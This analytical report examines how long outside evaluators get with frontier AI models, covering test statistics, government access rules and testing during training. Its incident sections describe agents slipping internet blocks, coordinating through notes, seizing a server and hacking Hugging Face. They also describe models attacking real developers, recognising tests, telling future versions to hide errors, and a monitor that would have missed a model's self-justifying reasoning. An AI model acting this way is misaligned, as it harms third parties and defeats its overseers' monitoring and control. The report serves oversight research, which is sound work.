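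Individual models differed widely from the average. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), so ten runs with that model alone would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, so ten runs with it would have had a 25% chance. None of the other five models misbehaved in this way in 44 runs combined, but each had only about nine runs.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and files in public with an offer to work together, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a login credential that another company's agent had left accessible. In the extreme case, if only one of the 122 runs would have gone wrong without this help, a separate set of ten runs would have had about an 8% chance of showing a problem. The true chance is probably between 8% and 57%.

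UK AISI also found that it had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, making the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. This may have encouraged rule-breaking. According to the security group Red Sky Alliance, the institute calls its figure a count rather than a rate for reasons like these.

### What a larger test showed

To measure the behaviour properly, UK AISI built a new test with 100 simulated scenarios and no connection to the real internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task. The last two columns apply the formula above to these rates.

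| Model | Runs | Rate | Chance of seeing it in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Over 99% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 98% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 57% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 52% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 299 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 3% | 898 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Unknown | Unknown |
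| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Unknown | Unknown |

An afternoon of testing would have exposed the failures in Mythos 5 and Astra. But ten runs each could easily have shown no difference between Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, whose measured failure rates were 8%, 1% and zero. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but even that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

UK AISI wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off the cyber filters that would normally block much of it, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so 300 runs of 100 scenarios provide less information than 300 different scenarios would.

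More runs do not remove every doubt, either. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developer intended. Anthropic's newer models considered this far more often and misbehaved less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real and how much came from the models recognising the test. Running the same scenarios another thousand times would give a more precise rate but would not answer that question.

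The investigation also shows that testing a model only with questions, which takes minutes, can make it look safer than it is. The researchers recreated the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm someone. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 pieces in place.

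Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number to 3 of 25 runs, a large improvement. But a team that tried the instruction in only five runs would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing no attacks, and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Noticing a problem and understanding it

UK AISI discovered the July behaviour when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on the morning of 28 July, not when it scored the test. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Without that alert, staff might have recorded which models solved the challenge and missed what some of them had done along the way. A short test can therefore produce evidence of a serious problem without leaving anyone enough time to read it.

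Testers have a lot to read. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the incident, UK AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. One person spending ten seconds on each message would need more than six years of full-time work to read them all. Software can do most of the scanning, but experts still have to check what it flags and judge what the model was trying to do.

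Explaining the behaviour took much longer than producing it. The July runs lasted four days, and UK AISI published its account of the incident about a week after the alert. Järviniemi and colleagues' investigation followed roughly three months after the incident. In that time, they built the new test, carried out thousands of runs, and discussed with Anthropic who could read the unedited transcripts.

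In separate incidents at Anthropic, Claude models reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be closed. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend. METR was to have access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Eight weeks is more than twice the longest pre-release testing period that OpenAI has published for METR. An investigation this deep would fit into a normal launch schedule only if it began well before the model was finished.

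### Breaking safeguards

Short tests work best on safeguards, because a single successful attack is enough to show a weakness. UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. When testers find a weakness that quickly, the developer has time to respond even in a one-week window.

A search that finds no complete vulnerability is harder to interpret. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. If experts find complete ones at a steady average rate, 40 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, a safeguard that they can break in less than about 13 hours on average. It would not rule out one that takes them 20 hours on average, and a determined attacker can spend far more time than that. FAR.AI still criticized the product because it thought the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring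 the system as it worked, which could become a single point of failure.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent only after its release, too late for OpenAI to fix them before customers began using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, and OpenAI published its account of the flaws 57 days later, so CAISI found them within that period.

CAISI's early access to the product was probably still useful. It takes time to understand how the parts of a complicated product work together, and staff who had done this before the launch could start their attacks sooner. But the discovery came after release, too late to protect the first users.

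NIST (2025) credited the work of CAISI and UK AISI with "concrete security improvements" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It did not tie Anthropic's improvements to a particular release, so it is unclear how many Anthropic users were exposed to the flaws before they were fixed. UK AISI described the work as a continuing collaboration in which its specialists identify vulnerabilities and help the developers strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers also gave the testers deep access to their systems. Testers who already know a company's safeguards can do more in the last two weeks before a launch than a team seeing them for the first time.

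### Can testing after release make up for a short window?

A few weeks before release are arguably enough if testers reuse their tests and continue testing afterwards. An existing test suite runs quickly, and staff can compare the results with those from earlier models. For example, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers three Anthropic models in one study. US AISI and UK AISI planned from the start to follow their 2024 tests with more extensive ones after release. If a later test goes badly, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can also tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

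The July incident supports part of this argument. UK AISI found Mythos 5's most alarming known behaviour in a test after Anthropic had released the model in June. Waiting for every possible test might have delayed the release for months, and testers might still not have thought of this one, because the institute built its supply-chain test only after such incidents had occurred.

But that is also a reason not to rely too heavily on reused tests. A suite from the spring of 2026 would have measured how well Mythos 5 could hack, but it probably wouldn't have scored whether the model attacked strangers. Reuse saves time on questions that testers already know how to ask. When a new model has abilities that its predecessors lacked, testers need time to explore it without a fixed list of tasks.

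The timing of the discovery matters too. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, which limited how many people could have run into the problem. With a general release, even a small failure rate could quickly produce many failures. Suppose a model fails in 0.9% of runs, a rate that 300 clean runs cannot rule out, and customers start 10,000 similar tasks on the first day. The model would fail about 90 times before the testers had begun their follow-up work.

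Some harm also happens too quickly for later testing to prevent. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found one in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software, which ran on 15 real computers within an hour. This happened during testing with the model's usual cyber safeguards off, rather than in customer use, but it suggests how soon a failure may cause harm.

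Monitoring the model in use could catch some failures that testers miss, since it covers far more runs than any test. However, it works only if the monitor recognises the failure. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's written reasoning presented its actions as acceptable.

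How much testing can wait until after release therefore depends on what the developer could still undo. Testers can reasonably leave flaws in a filter to a follow-up test if the model is hosted, its customers are a small, known group, and the developer is ready to act within a day. The case for waiting is much weaker when anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies or force users to install a repair. Any test that could change the decision to release such a model has to happen before release.

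## What length of access do agreements and rules provide for?

Neither the American nor the British government guarantees its testers a minimum number of days with a model before release. The closest thing to a guarantee is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the US government access to models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before certain other organisations receive them. Developers may decline or offer fewer days.

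### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

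The order sets the access period at "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that handed over its model two days ahead would still comply. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes "a window of 30 days", which sounds more definite than the order's wording.

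Some accounts also changed when the access period ends. The Straits Times' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, an AFP report, describes the order as giving the government access before public release. But trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, may receive a model long before the public does. If partners get a model on 15 March and the public gets it on 1 June, a 30-day period ending on the partners' date means the government could have the model from 13 February, 108 days before the public. A 30-day period ending at the public launch would start on 2 May, almost seven weeks after the partners got the model.

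The order's end point is therefore the more cautious of the two. However, the order doesn't specify whether the agencies keep their access once the partners have theirs, and the agencies get no extra time if a developer releases a model to everyone on the same day.

The order covers only models above a certain level of hacking ability. The agencies measure this ability with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

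It is also unclear whether the 30 days include the time the NSA needs to decide whether a model is covered. Developers can ask for this decision while a model is still "under development", so the NSA could make it early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, but concedes that this would take more time. If the assessors worked within the 30 days, the agencies would have less time for their own tests.

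The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the agencies can't use it to make a developer hand over a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, which means a developer can't use it to make the agencies finish within 30 days.

### From 90 days to 30

A draft from May asked for 90 days. Gold writes in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that CNN had seen this draft and that many companies wanted a shorter review because models were developing so quickly. According to AFP, the companies pushed for 14 days and the final 30 was a compromise, which would put it much closer to their figure than to the draft's.

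The White House planned to sign the order on 20 May but postponed the ceremony when some invited executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and thought it might hold back AI development. AFP, citing Politico and other media, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had called him to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. White House staff had believed that Sacks supported the order. Senior advisers and cabinet members met on 1 June, and Trump signed the shorter version the next day.

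The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were the main reason for the pressure for a review. Agencies need time to find out what such a model can do, and owners of vulnerable systems need time to repair them. In July the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might still be too short to identify the risks.

AFP and CNN report no technical reason for choosing 90, 14 or 30 days. They also don't make clear whether the draft and the companies were counting back from the same event. The choice of event can matter more than the number of days. In the example above, 14 days before the partners' release is 1 March, while 90 days before the public release is 3 March, so the shorter period would give the government the model two days earlier.

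The three periods allow very different numbers of runs on long tasks. If each run on Zero Energy took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run, testers could fit 7 consecutive runs into 14 days, 16 into 30 days and 50 into 90 days. Having 30 days would let them correct their set-up about twice as many times as the 14 days the companies wanted.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are a rough test of the companies' argument that models develop too quickly for a long review. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July (45 days later), Fable 5.1 on 1 September (39 days), Opus 5.5 on 22 September (21 days) and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (6 days).

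The last two intervals are shorter than 30 days, but agencies can review more than one model at a time. If every release had followed a 30-day review, the agencies would have had three sets of Anthropic models at once for a few days at the end of August. With 90-day reviews, they would have had four sets at once for most of July. Anthropic could have kept its schedule in both cases if the models had been ready early enough.

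There would be long delays if the agencies could review only one release at a time. The table shows how late each release would have been, assuming that Anthropic handed over each model exactly 14, 30 or 90 days before its actual release date and that the agencies always used the full period.

| Actual release | Delay with 14-day reviews | Delay with 30-day reviews | Delay with 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
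| 9 June | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 24 July | 0 days | 0 days | 45 days |
| 1 September | 0 days | 0 days | 96 days |
| 22 September | 0 days | 9 days | 165 days |
| 28 September | 8 days | 33 days | 249 days |

If each review took 90 days, the queue would grow with every release, because Anthropic released a model every 28 days on average. The real queue could be longer, because other developers' models would be in it too, or shorter, because some of these models may fall below the threshold.

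A long review also uses up much of the time in which a model is the newest of its kind. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 84 days, and Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 after 60. If Anthropic had held back Opus 5 for 90 days after finishing it, and kept to its schedule for Opus 5.5, the newer model would have come out first. A 30-day wait would have taken up half of the 60 days Opus 5 had as the newest Opus model. This is a good argument against 90 days of pure waiting, but a weaker one against 30, because a developer can spend part of that time finishing safeguards and preparing the launch, which it would have to do anyway.

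### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. A White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration would discuss it with industry on 4 August. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

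The available information comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on three people connected with the order, who said the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and exempts open ones. During the review, the models run in secure environments, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of them for 30 days. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

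If these accounts are right, the order's maximum has become a fixed period in practice. The limit on employees' use would also be new, and would address harm a model might do inside the company, which a review tied only to the release date can miss. But both accounts are brief and second-hand, and "before release" could mean that the 30 days end when the partners get the model or when the public does.

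The reported exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because developers cannot recall them after release. The reason may be practical, since the strongest American models are closed. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the reviews would cover only the top models from US developers.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that the government could publish the threshold that triggers a review while keeping its test methods classified, much as it has long done with export controls on encryption and computer chips. The Semafor article expresses less concern, saying that there is not yet much of a method to hide and that the government may gain a strategic advantage from seeing new hacking abilities first and keeping them private.

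His argument could justify secrecy about the tests and their results, but it does little to justify secrecy about the number of days. An attacker would learn nothing from that number about how the agencies test a model, and developers need it to plan a launch. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticizes the White House for largely leaving open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, so that large companies know the rules and smaller ones have to guess. A coalition from the left and the right has called for publication.

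It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews are. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy points out that in the eight weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. The shutdown relied on a different legal power, and the executive order contains no penalty for refusing a review. But a company that has seen the government suspend a competitor's models may still hesitate to refuse.

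The public does not know which developers take part in the programme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA has a central role in the testing, but that its deputy director did not name the companies. So there is no public example of a developer giving the agencies 30 days of access, or any other length, under the framework.

The administration has since added commitments that don't concern the length of access. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. In October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates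 for carrying out the accord. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) include hiring an external auditor by 31 December and having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but not a period of government access before release.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI can also test unreleased models under its own agreements with developers. The agreements it announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover national security and public safety more broadly than the order does, so they can include the biological and chemical risks that the order leaves out. Like the centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, they allow testing before and after release. None of the public accounts of the May agreements gives a number of days.

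Gold reports that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by early June. She gives no reason, and its absence doesn't show that the agreements have ended.

Without a fixed testing period, CAISI and the developer can allow six weeks for a model with new abilities and three days for a small update, without having to settle what legally counts as a new model. They can also extend a test that finds something worrying. But if the developer brings its launch forward, CAISI has no agreed minimum to invoke. A clause guaranteeing ten working days with the final checkpoint, for example, would at least require the developer to ask for an exception.

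The executive order also limits NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to advising through the Secretary of Commerce, while the NSA decides which models are covered. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing still had if companies were also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether the May agreements have given it more time with models than before.

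### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026). A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with allies, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

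The story came from Politico. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek news report, retells it in detail and attributes it to the senior official and another person with knowledge of the matter. A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report is well supported because it has sources in both governments.

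Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, and wrote in its launch post that only a group of US organisations could use the model for now. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's story, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

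The British government responded that UK AISI continued to work closely with Washington and with both companies. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already told a parliamentary committee by letter that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the same letter pointed to the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release. That test suggests US agencies either finished with Astra early enough to leave the institute some time, or had not yet asked to go first, in which case the official's claim that the policy applied to every new model would be an exaggeration.

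The request also fits the wording of the executive order, which gives the US government access before "other trusted partners". If UK AISI counts as one of those partners, American testers could have the model for up to 30 days before the institute does. The order doesn't mention foreign governments, so this is only one possible reading.

When two testers work in sequence, the second can lose more than it seems. If there are T days before release and the first tester has the model alone for U days, the second has T − U days left. But some of the work takes about the same time however short the window is. Suppose UK AISI needs three days to connect its tools and two days to check and report its results, and the developer allows 21 days in total.

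| Days US agencies test alone | UK AISI's access window | Days left for UK AISI to run tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 days | 16 |
| 7 | 14 days | 9 |
| 14 | 7 days | 2 |
| 21 | 0 days | 0 |

If US agencies take the first 14 days, UK AISI loses two-thirds of its access window and seven-eighths of its testing time, leaving two days for tests. That would be enough for some automated tests, but hardly enough to complete a run as long as Astra's on Zero Energy, correct a mistake and try again.

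The developer could avoid this by giving US agencies the model two weeks earlier or launching two weeks later. If US agencies get an earlier checkpoint than UK AISI does, they may no longer be testing the same model. The developer could also let both test at once, as US AISI and UK AISI did in 2024, though they might then have to share its technical staff and any request limits.

The US government's reason for testing first is partly persuasive. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous even in a tester's hands, as UK AISI's July incident showed. A second tester can also save time if the first shares its results and explains how it got its tools to work. But the two-week wait for American testing is useful only if the agencies find flaws in American systems and the owners start fixing them before more people get the model.

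The White House seems to have dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

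UK AISI tested OpenAI's next launch, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November, which supports the Telegraph's account. The institute has also tested Mythos 5.1 since its launch. Neither test shows whether US agencies still get access first. They might have started testing GPT-6.2 Astra a month before UK AISI, or on the same day.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter appears to give 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, though the exact wording needs checking.

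The European figure of twenty business days, or four weeks, is close to the 30 days in Trump's order. It applies to teams that evaluate a model for its developer, whether they are staff or outside specialists, and not to government institutes. It is also an example of how much time good evaluation work needs, whereas the 30 days is the most that developers are asked to give under the order.

The European approach is better for testers because it starts from how much time the work needs. A developer that gave its evaluators only five days would have to explain why that was enough, which the American order does not require. However, a developer could satisfy the European example by using its own staff as evaluators and still give an outside institute very little time.

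California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, focus on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. As passed, neither appears to require a minimum period of testing by the government or anyone else outside the company.

Congress could set a national minimum for how long testers get access. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft bill that includes security testing of frontier models. It suggests that members consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release. A law that required testing but set no minimum time would still let a developer give testers its model only a few days before launch.

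## What does this record imply for outside access during training?

Nearly all the testing periods covered so far began when the model was almost finished and ended with its release. That timing suits risks that begin at release. It doesn't help when a model causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI attacked another company. The testing record supports giving outside testers access during post-training, with short tests on many checkpoints and full tests on a few. The case for outside testing during the initial training run is much weaker.

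### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for material that would help them solve their test tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, traces the behaviour to training runs in May.

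| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get around its internet block and fails |
| 12 to 13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another on an internal server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 26 to 27 June | Agents take control of the server, and staff investigate an alert but let the test continue |
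| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it with the break-in |

The first attempt to get around the controls came 64 days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

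Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that starts testers' access a set time before release would never have given them access to this model, because it had no release date.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates that model's system card to 9 July. A 30-day window ending at its public launch would therefore have opened on 9 June, a month after the first attempt.

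Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. This is mostly right, though late testing did pick up a related tendency. On 26 June, METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but it could not have known from them that agents were taking over a server inside OpenAI.

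METR might not have learned of this through earlier access to the model alone, either. Testers who query a checkpoint through an interface usually run its commands on their own virtual computers, so they would not have seen OpenAI's server. They would have needed the transcripts of the training runs or the security alerts. OpenAI's staff had both and still let the June test continue. An outsider with the same records and no stake in the schedule might have pressed harder for a halt, but that is speculation.

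Even the later investigation left out the two months in which the behaviour developed. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI noted that the agents were running without the safeguards it uses in its products, and that those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A test of the released product, with those safeguards on, would therefore probably have found no problem. METR had already argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing before release does not adequately manage the risk.

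### Where outside testing could start

The smallest change would be for developers to give testers the near-final candidate sooner. This model follows instructions, uses tools and has most of its safeguards, so testers can run all their tests, and the results will mostly apply to the version users get. But adding testing time at this stage can delay the launch. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 15 days before release. To give METR 40 days with the same checkpoint, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch by 25 days.

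Checkpoints from earlier in post-training are available without such a delay. Testers could use them to measure how quickly the model is getting better at hacking or long tasks, and whether bad behavior such as cheating is becoming more common. They could also check whether a developer's fix removed a problem or only made it less visible.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the fullest case for testing during training. It focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developer. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. If a model acquires these two traits at different times, there could be a period in post-training when it schemes clumsily or writes its plans down plainly, and a later checkpoint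 might show neither.

Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and concedes that scheming could also emerge without anyone ever being able to detect it. Some evidence suggests that training produces behaviour worth watching for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from the user. Apollo's own work with OpenAI found that, as training goes on, models can come to favour whatever their grader rewards over what the user asked for.

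Checkpoints from the initial training run are much harder to use. Even the nearly finished o1 of 2024 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and a model that has only learned to predict text is far worse at both, so an agent test on such a checkpoint would mainly measure formatting. In the earlier example of a 30-command task, a model that formatted 97% of its commands correctly would finish 40% of its attempts. At 90% it would finish 4%, and at 80% about one in 800.

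Testers could still measure the model's knowledge, because this doesn't require it to follow instructions. They could show it a few solved multiple-choice questions followed by an unsolved one, and check which answer it gives the highest probability. For example, this would show whether it answers more virology questions correctly than the previous model. The method would not measure refusals, which the developer has not yet trained, or how the model behaves when pursuing a goal.

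The most practical use of an early knowledge test may be to help testers decide what to prepare. UK AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy exercise. If an institute learned three months before release that a model was unusually strong in some field, it could at least start writing harder questions.

The model also poses less risk during pretraining, when it is only learning to predict text and takes no actions. In post-training, the developer gives it tools and sets it tasks. The first break-out attempt at OpenAI happened during such a training run, when an agent could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. Apollo's proposal covers only post-training, although it asks for more access than any government institute is known to have had.

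### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer spends 90 days on initial training and 60 on post-training, and releases the model on day 150. These training lengths are invented, and real ones vary a great deal. One outside team needs 21 days for a full evaluation, the longest period OpenAI published for METR's work in 2025. The team starts each evaluation with the newest checkpoint and reports on its last day.

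In 150 days the team can complete at most seven evaluations one after another, with three days to spare. This is less supervision than the number suggests, because the first evaluation would be of an untrained network and the next four would be of models that have not started post-training. Only the last two would cover post-training, using checkpoints from its 15th and 36th days. On release day, the newest result would be for a checkpoint that is 24 days old.

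When each result arrives, it describes the model as it was 21 days earlier, a gap of about a third of post-training. By the time the next result replaces it, it is 42 days out of date. If the developer asked the team halfway through post-training what its current model could do, the team could only describe a much earlier version.

A short automated suite would let the team test checkpoints more often. Suppose the developer provides a checkpoint every five days of post-training, starting on the first day. A fixed set of tests runs on each checkpoint overnight, and a team member spends the next day checking the results. Even if this checking occupied the whole team for one day in five, a full evaluation would take about 26 days instead of 21, and two would still fit into the 60 days.

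| During post-training | Full evaluations only | Short suite plus full evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints tested | 2 | 12, of which 2 in full |
| Age of the newest result | 21 to 42 days | 2 to 7 days for the short suite |
| Training between tested checkpoints | 21 days | 5 days |

The last row matters when a behaviour changes suddenly. Apollo suggests taking two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently and examining only the training data used between them. That data covers a twelfth of post-training if checkpoints are five days apart, but about a third if they are 21 days apart, so the developer has to share more data and the testers have to search more.

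The short suite would need to be fairly large to be useful. With 100 tasks and a success rate around 30%, two equally good checkpoints could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by luck. To distinguish a five-point change from luck, the team would need about 650 tasks, or somewhat fewer if it used the same ones each time. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints in a series of 12 would also carry about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm, at the usual 5% threshold and if the 11 comparisons are independent. The team could rule out most false alarms by rerunning the suite before starting a full evaluation.

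A fixed suite also covers only what its designers thought of. It would have been good at detecting a jump in a model's hacking scores but poor at detecting that agents had started leaving each other notes, so someone still needs to run full evaluations and read transcripts. This division of labour is familiar to developers. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI's own safety framework pairs automated evaluations, which it can run often, with deeper expert assessments.

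### What governments have tried

Government institutes have tested several unfinished models: early versions of o1 and o3, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has been giving outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4.

As far as the public accounts show, all of this testing happened before a launch rather than throughout training. The developer chose a checkpoint as a release approached and gave it to the testers. The Mythos case came closest to repeated testing, but the tests took place at only two points. No public account describes an institute testing a model during its initial training.

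Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, goes slightly further, because it lets developers ask for a ruling on "model(s) under development". The agencies can hardly send their classified tests to the developer, so government staff would have to run them on the unfinished model. A developer that asked early would therefore give the government access during training, well before the 30-day period.

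The provision has gaps. Only the developer can start the process, and the order doesn't specify which checkpoint the agencies should judge or whether their judgment still holds after the model improves. If a developer asked halfway through post-training and was told its model fell below the threshold, the finished model might well be above it. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed a simulation that the first one could not. It also isn't public whether any developer has asked.

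### The pledges of September 2026

Two months after the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI offered outsiders far more than access to a model checkpoint. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

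Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

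By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to a team of six from METR, which has no comparable business with it. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from the security industry. Most were positive, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He works for a security company, but the team's small size relative to the volume of documents supports his view.

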